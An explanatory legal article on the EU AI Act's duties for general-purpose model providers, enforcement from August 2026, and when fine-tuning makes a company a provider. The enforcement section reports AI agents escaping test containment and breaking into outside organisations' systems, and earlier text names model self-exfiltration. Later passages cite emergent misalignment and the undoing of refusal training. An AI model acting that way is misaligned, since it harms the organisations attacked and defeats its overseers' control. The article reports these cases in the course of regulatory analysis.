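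Article 55 adds four duties. The provider must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model behave badly. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. Reportable incidents include "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies its own parameters to an outside system, and serious cybersecurity breaches, such as the theft of a model's parameters.

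### The code of practice and older models

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out specific measures for meeting the duties in Articles 53 and 55. Signing is voluntary. The European Commission focuses its checks on whether signatories follow the code, and it may reduce a fine in view of their efforts to do so. A company that opts out of a chapter loses these benefits for the subject that chapter covers.

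Providers that have not signed the code of practice must show that their own measures are adequate, for instance by comparing them with the code, and can expect more requests for information. The code does not create a legal presumption of compliance, as official technical standards would, so a signatory can still be in breach of the Act.

Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. They do not have to retrain a model or make it unlearn data if this is impossible or would be a disproportionate burden, but they must disclose and justify any gaps. The later deadline covers an older model throughout its life. The Commission treats a provider's updates as part of the same model, so the deadline seems to cover updated versions too, unless they come from a new large training run.

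### Open-source models

Providers of open-source models need not prepare the two sets of documentation or appoint an authorised representative, unless the model poses systemic risk. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a training summary, because releasing a model's parameters reveals little about its training data.

The European Commission applies three tests.

First, the licence must allow anyone to obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. It may require users to credit the developer or to share modified versions on the same terms. It may also contain proportionate safety restrictions, but it must not limit the model to research or non-commercial use.

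The provider also must not make money from access to the model. Charging businesses while letting academics use it free counts as monetisation, as does offering the model only on a website that carries paid advertising. Collecting users' personal data also counts, unless the provider needs it solely for the model's security. The provider may sell optional support or premium versions as long as the model itself remains freely available.

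Finally, the provider must publish the model's parameters, including its weights, along with information on its architecture and use. The information must be clear enough for others to run the model and build it into their own systems.

Suppose a Japanese company publishes a model with seven billion parameters free of charge under the Apache 2.0 licence, with all the required information. This permissive licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model, even in closed commercial products, if they keep the required notices. The company needs neither a representative nor the two sets of documentation.

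The result would be different under Meta's licence for its Llama 3 models. A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out must ask Meta for a separate licence. The Commission lists such user limits among the terms that disqualify a licence, so the Japanese company would have all the ordinary duties. The recitals require that users can "freely" use the model, and a licence that excludes some users does not meet that standard, even if the limit affects only a few very large companies and everyone else can still inspect the model.

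Article 2(12) is a separate exemption for open-source AI *systems*. If the Japanese company also released a free and open-source chatbot built on its model, the transparency duties in Article 50 would still apply to the chatbot, and the copyright and summary duties would still apply to the model. A firm that sold a closed product built on the model would have the ordinary duties of a system provider for that product.

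### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information, evaluate models and require providers to reduce risks or withdraw a model. The Commission can also impose fines up to the Act's usual ceiling of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the office's evaluation unit at only 36 people just before these powers took effect.

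The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports that more than 30 providers received requests. Some concerned the safety of the most advanced models. Others concerned copyright and transparency, and went especially to companies that had not published training summaries or had stayed out of voluntary talks with the office.

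The AI Office has also opened a reporting channel for downstream providers. Under Article 89(2), they can file a reasoned complaint that a model provider has breached the Act. The maker of the legal research tool could use it if the model's provider refused to supply the required information. Whistleblowers and members of the public have their own separate channels.

In October, the inquiry turned to incidents in which AI agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained access to the systems of three outside organisations. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office considered them insufficient and sent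 formal requests. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, dated 25 November, confirms requests to the two companies. The AI Office asked about every case in which a model had escaped containment, and asked whether the EU was affected and what the companies had changed since. The Commission does not appear to have fined any model provider by early December.

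Some lawyers argue that Article 2(8) exempts such tests from the Act. But the Commission told Soares (2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*) that the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks apply from the start of the main training run until the model's retirement. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there was no clear consensus, and pointed out that the Act is product legislation, built around concepts such as placing on the market.

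The notification rule in Article 52 supports the Commission's position, because a duty that can arise before training ends makes little sense if every duty begins at release. The Commission's argument is strongest when the developer later releases the model, because the developer is then clearly the provider and its duties can also cover the model's development. If a model never leaves the company, the Commission would first have to show that internal use can count as placing it on the market.

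## When does fine-tuning a model make someone its provider?

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new data, usually to make it better at a particular job. For example, the maker of the legal research tool might take an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) and train it on a few million court judgments. This may make the toolmaker a model provider as well as the provider of its tool.

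Recital 97 of the Act says that companies may modify or fine-tune general-purpose models "into new models", but no article sets a test for when this happens. Article 25 covers changes to high-risk systems, not models. Recital 109 adds only that when a model is modified, a model provider's duties should be limited to the modification.

Hacker and Holweg argue in *The regulation of fine-tuning* that Recital 109 does not apply only to original providers that update their own models. The recital could be read that way, but they reject this reading because a company could then fine-tune a model with systemic risk on hate speech and release the result, and nobody would have to assess the new risks. The company would not be a provider, and the original developer did not make the change and may not know about it.

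### The one-third criterion

The European Commission agrees that a fine-tuner can become a provider, but expects this to be rare. Its 2025 guidelines use the term "downstream modifier" for a company that changes a model and is neither the original provider nor acting for it. The modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicator of a significant change is that the modifier used more than a third as much compute as was used to train the original model.

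Because the one-third threshold is only an indicator, a smaller modification could still make someone a provider. The European Commission is more categorical on its FAQ page, where it says modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances, specifically when" they pass one third. But it also promises there to assess each case individually, so the guidelines' wording is safer to rely on.

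Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less than a third of the original training compute. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, each token takes about as much compute in fine-tuning as in the original training. To cross the threshold, a modifier therefore has to train on more than a third as much text as the original developer did. If the toolmaker's model has seven billion parameters and its developer trained it on 10 trillion tokens, the original compute is about 4.2×10^23 FLOP and the threshold is 1.4×10^23. Fine-tuning it on 10 billion tokens of court judgments would take 4.2×10^20 FLOP, or 0.1% of the original.

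### When the original compute is unknown

Developers do not always publish their training compute. If the modifier cannot be expected to know the figure and cannot estimate it, the Commission uses a fixed threshold instead. The threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for original models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for those without.

| Original model's compute (FLOP) | Systemic risk? | Threshold if known or estimated | Fallback threshold |
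|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2×10^23 | No | 1.4×10^23 | 3.3×10^22 |
| 6×10^24 | No | 2×10^24 | 3.3×10^22 |
| 9×10^24 | No | 3×10^24 | 3.3×10^22 |
| 6×10^25 | Yes | 2×10^25 | 3.3×10^24 |

The fallback is calculated as if the original model had used only the minimum training compute for its category, so it is nearly always lower than the true threshold. For the model with 9×10^24 FLOP, it is 90 times lower. Suppose that model has 100 billion parameters and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens. A modifier that knows this can train it on 5 trillion tokens before reaching the true threshold, but one that cannot find out reaches the fallback after about 56 billion. Customers are therefore more likely to become providers when the developer does not disclose these figures.

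A modifier can avoid the fallback by making a reasonable estimate. *GPAI Consultation*, the research institute FIZ Karlsruhe's response to the draft guidelines, reports that a model's parameter count is usually easy to find, but doubts that the compute measure is workable because other necessary figures may be unavailable. The Commission accepts estimates within a margin of 30%. If the estimate is 6×10^24 FLOP, the actual compute could therefore be anywhere from 4.2×10^24 to 7.8×10^24, and the true threshold could be between 1.4×10^24 and 2.6×10^24.

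### What counts as training compute

For a model without systemic risk, the Commission counts only compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. For a model with systemic risk, or to determine whether a model has systemic risk, it uses a broader, cumulative total. This total also includes the compute used to produce any existing parameters the developer builds on, and the compute used to generate synthetic training data that is not publicly accessible, even if the developer discards most of that data.

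Neither measure includes testing or failed experiments. The cumulative total also leaves out the compute used to train the "parent" model in distillation, where a developer trains one model to imitate another.

Compute used for reinforcement learning is harder to classify. The model produces many trial answers and learns from their scores, and producing the answers can take much of the compute. The cumulative total should include that compute, since it improves the model's capabilities. It is debatable whether it also "directly" contributes to parameter updates, as the narrower measure requires.

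### Passing 10^25 FLOP in two steps

Suppose a modifier spends 2×10^24 FLOP on a model that took 9×10^24 FLOP to train. The modification uses less than a third of the original compute, but it brings the total to 1.1×10^25 FLOP, above the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk.

It is unclear who, if anyone, is the provider of this model. The original developer stopped training below 10^25 FLOP, and the guidelines do not count another company's work as part of its model's lifecycle. The modifier has not reached the one-third threshold. Applied mechanically, the guidelines would leave nobody responsible for notifying the Commission about a model presumed to have systemic risk, or for assessing that risk.

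The European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission Guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025) proposed a rule that the final guidelines omit. A modifier would have become the provider of a model with systemic risk if the compute used to train the original model and the compute used to modify it together exceeded 10^25 FLOP, and the modifier knew, or should have known, the original figure. The reason was that nobody would have assessed the original model for systemic risk. Hacker and Holweg supported the rule because it would stop companies from avoiding the duties by dividing development between them.

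The modifier is still the best candidate for provider. The one-third figure is only an indicator. The underlying test includes a significant change in systemic risk, and passing the Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is good evidence of such a change. The modifier could reply that the Commission considered an express rule and left it out, and that a model does not suddenly become dangerous at that threshold. The modifier would be wise to ask the AI Office before releasing the model.

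The fallback makes the result even stranger. A modifier that could neither know nor estimate the original compute would have used 60 times the fallback threshold and would count as a provider. A competitor that did the same training but knew or could estimate the original compute could argue that it was not a provider.

### What the new provider owes

Anyone who becomes a provider by modifying a model has to document only the modification. Their copyright policy and public training summary need to cover only the data they used for the modification. The rule on authorised representatives also applies to them.

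The duties are much heavier if the original model has systemic risk. The Commission then presumes that the modified model has it too, so the new provider must notify the Commission and meet the duties in Article 55. Under the draft guidelines, these duties would not have been limited to the modification, and the provider would have had to assess the modified model anew. The final text omits this, but it is hard to see how anyone could assess the risks of a modification without testing the whole model. The new provider is unlikely to be a small company, because it will have used more than 3.3×10^24 FLOP for the modification, about 33 times the compute threshold for a general-purpose model, unless the original model was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP and the Commission designated it as having systemic risk.

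An original provider never creates a new model by training its own model further, so it just updates its existing documentation. The draft would have applied a compute threshold to original providers as well, but according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), the final version applies it only to downstream actors. The same training could therefore create a new model when a downstream company does it but not when the original provider does.

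Who counts as the provider also affects the compliance deadline. The original provider of a model from before August 2025 seems to keep its 2027 deadline even for later updates, but a third party that changes the model significantly appears to have no such grace period (Clifford Chance, *GPAI Guidelines Insights*, 2025). In *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, Endal, Vcric and colleagues (2025) find it unclear how the third party can comply when the original provider may not yet have to. Recital 109 reduces the problem because the third party needs to document only its own changes.

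### Fine-tuning through an API

Customers can also fine-tune some models without having a copy of them. They upload training data through an API, and the developer trains a customised version on its own servers. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Protecting Safeguards from Fine-tuning* (2025), in November 2025 OpenAI offered this for several GPT-4.1 models and Google for several versions of Gemini 2.0 and 2.5. Anthropic offered it only for the older and smaller Claude 3 Haiku, through Amazon.

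In a footnote, the European Commission leaves open whether the customer or the original provider is the modifier when a customer fine-tunes a model through the provider's API. An important factor may be who controls the model's weights. This is normally the original provider, which suggests that the customised version is part of the provider's existing model and that the customer is not a model provider.

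However, the customer chooses the data and the aim, and Article 3(3) also covers a company that has a model developed and markets it under its own name. A customer that paid for a very large training run and then sold the result as its own model might still be the provider. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office, in a newer FAQ, considers both the level of modification and operational control over the resulting system.

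### Smaller and repeated changes

The guidelines do not specify who is responsible for a modification that is too small to create a new provider. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) infers that the original provider remains responsible. Because the Act does not oblige modifiers to report their changes, the firm advises providers to use contracts that require reports of any fine-tuning and include audit rights and compensation for fines. Such terms are difficult to combine with an open-source licence, which must let anyone modify the model freely.

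Orrick's inference is doubtful, at least for open-weight models. The Commission defines a model's lifecycle by the work that the provider does or has others do on its behalf, so it doesn't cover fine-tuning by an unrelated party. It is more likely that nobody has to document a small change under the model rules, though the modifier may still have duties as the provider of a system that uses the model.

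Renaming the model might also matter. Hacker and Holweg argue that a company that puts its own name on someone else's general-purpose model becomes its provider, by analogy with the rebranding rule for high-risk systems. They would apply this to a name like "PromptCompany-GPT" but not to an invented one like "UnicornGPT". Orrick also suggests an exception for models marketed under the modifier's name. But lawmakers confined the rebranding rule to high-risk systems, and the Commission requires a significant change to the model. Endal and colleagues describe an IT company that sold chatbots based on GPT-4 under its own brand. It had changed only the prompts and the documents the chatbots could consult, and concluded that it was not a model provider.

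A company might fine-tune a model ten times, using 4% of the original compute each time. Orrick points out that the guidelines do not specify whether these amounts should be added together, and recommends keeping a running total. Adding them makes sense for a single company, which could otherwise avoid the threshold by splitting one training run into parts. It is harder to justify when several companies modify the model in turn, because the last one may have contributed very little.

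### Is compute a good test?

Compute is fairly easy to estimate, and it lets the European Commission set a relative threshold that treats small and large models alike. The draft had used a fixed threshold of about 3×10^21 FLOP for models without systemic risk. A company would have reached it after training a model with 400 billion parameters on only 1.25 billion tokens, but would have needed 500 billion tokens for a model with one billion parameters. Under the one-third rule, the amount of data a company can use before reaching the threshold is the same fraction of the original training data for both models.

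The high threshold also spares most businesses extra paperwork. AFME's *Consultation Commission guidelines to clarify the scope of the general-purpose AI rules*, written for financial firms, asked the Commission to treat fine-tuning as part of a deployer's ordinary business. The software industry group BSA (2025) wanted a flexible, risk-based approach instead of rigid compute thresholds. But flexible rules can be vague, and Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) already criticises the lack of detail about what a "significant change" is.

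The main objection is that a modification can greatly change a model's risks even if it takes little compute. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) gives the example of a model whose developer has trained it to refuse advice on acquiring chemical weapons. Someone else might be able to undo that training. Modifications can also cause harm unintentionally. Hacker and Holweg cite research on "emergent misalignment", in which even a small amount of fine-tuning makes a model behave badly in unexpected ways.

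Hacker and Holweg would keep the one-third threshold for its clarity but add "consequence scanning", a structured check for major new risks. A company that found such risks would become a provider even if it had used little compute. Fine-tuning on well-curated industrial data would normally pass the check, while fine-tuning on hate speech would not. The check would catch dangerous cases that the compute threshold misses, but every company that fine-tuned a model would have to do it, and two companies could reasonably disagree about what counts as a major risk.

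Because downstream developers are numerous and may lack the information to test a model properly, Williams and colleagues recommend that regulators first require the original developers to reduce the risks of later modification, for instance by restricting what others can change. They also recommend adding targeted duties for downstream developers who can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

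The Commission's approach is close to this for models with systemic risk. It justifies the one-third threshold by saying that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee the effects of such large modifications, which implies that the provider should take smaller ones into account. This works best when the provider keeps the weights and can block harmful fine-tuning, because it has little control once it has published them. The Future of Life Institute found no tamper-resistant safeguards in OpenAI's gpt-oss models or Google's Gemma family, whose weights anyone can download. If the original model has no systemic risk, its provider does not have to assess such risks.

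The main test in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) could cover a dangerous modification that uses little compute, because the test's criteria include systemic risk as well as compute. The Commission would have to apply the test that way despite the categorical wording of its FAQ. It has promised to review the guidelines when experience or technology requires it, but its page for them still offers the July 2025 version.
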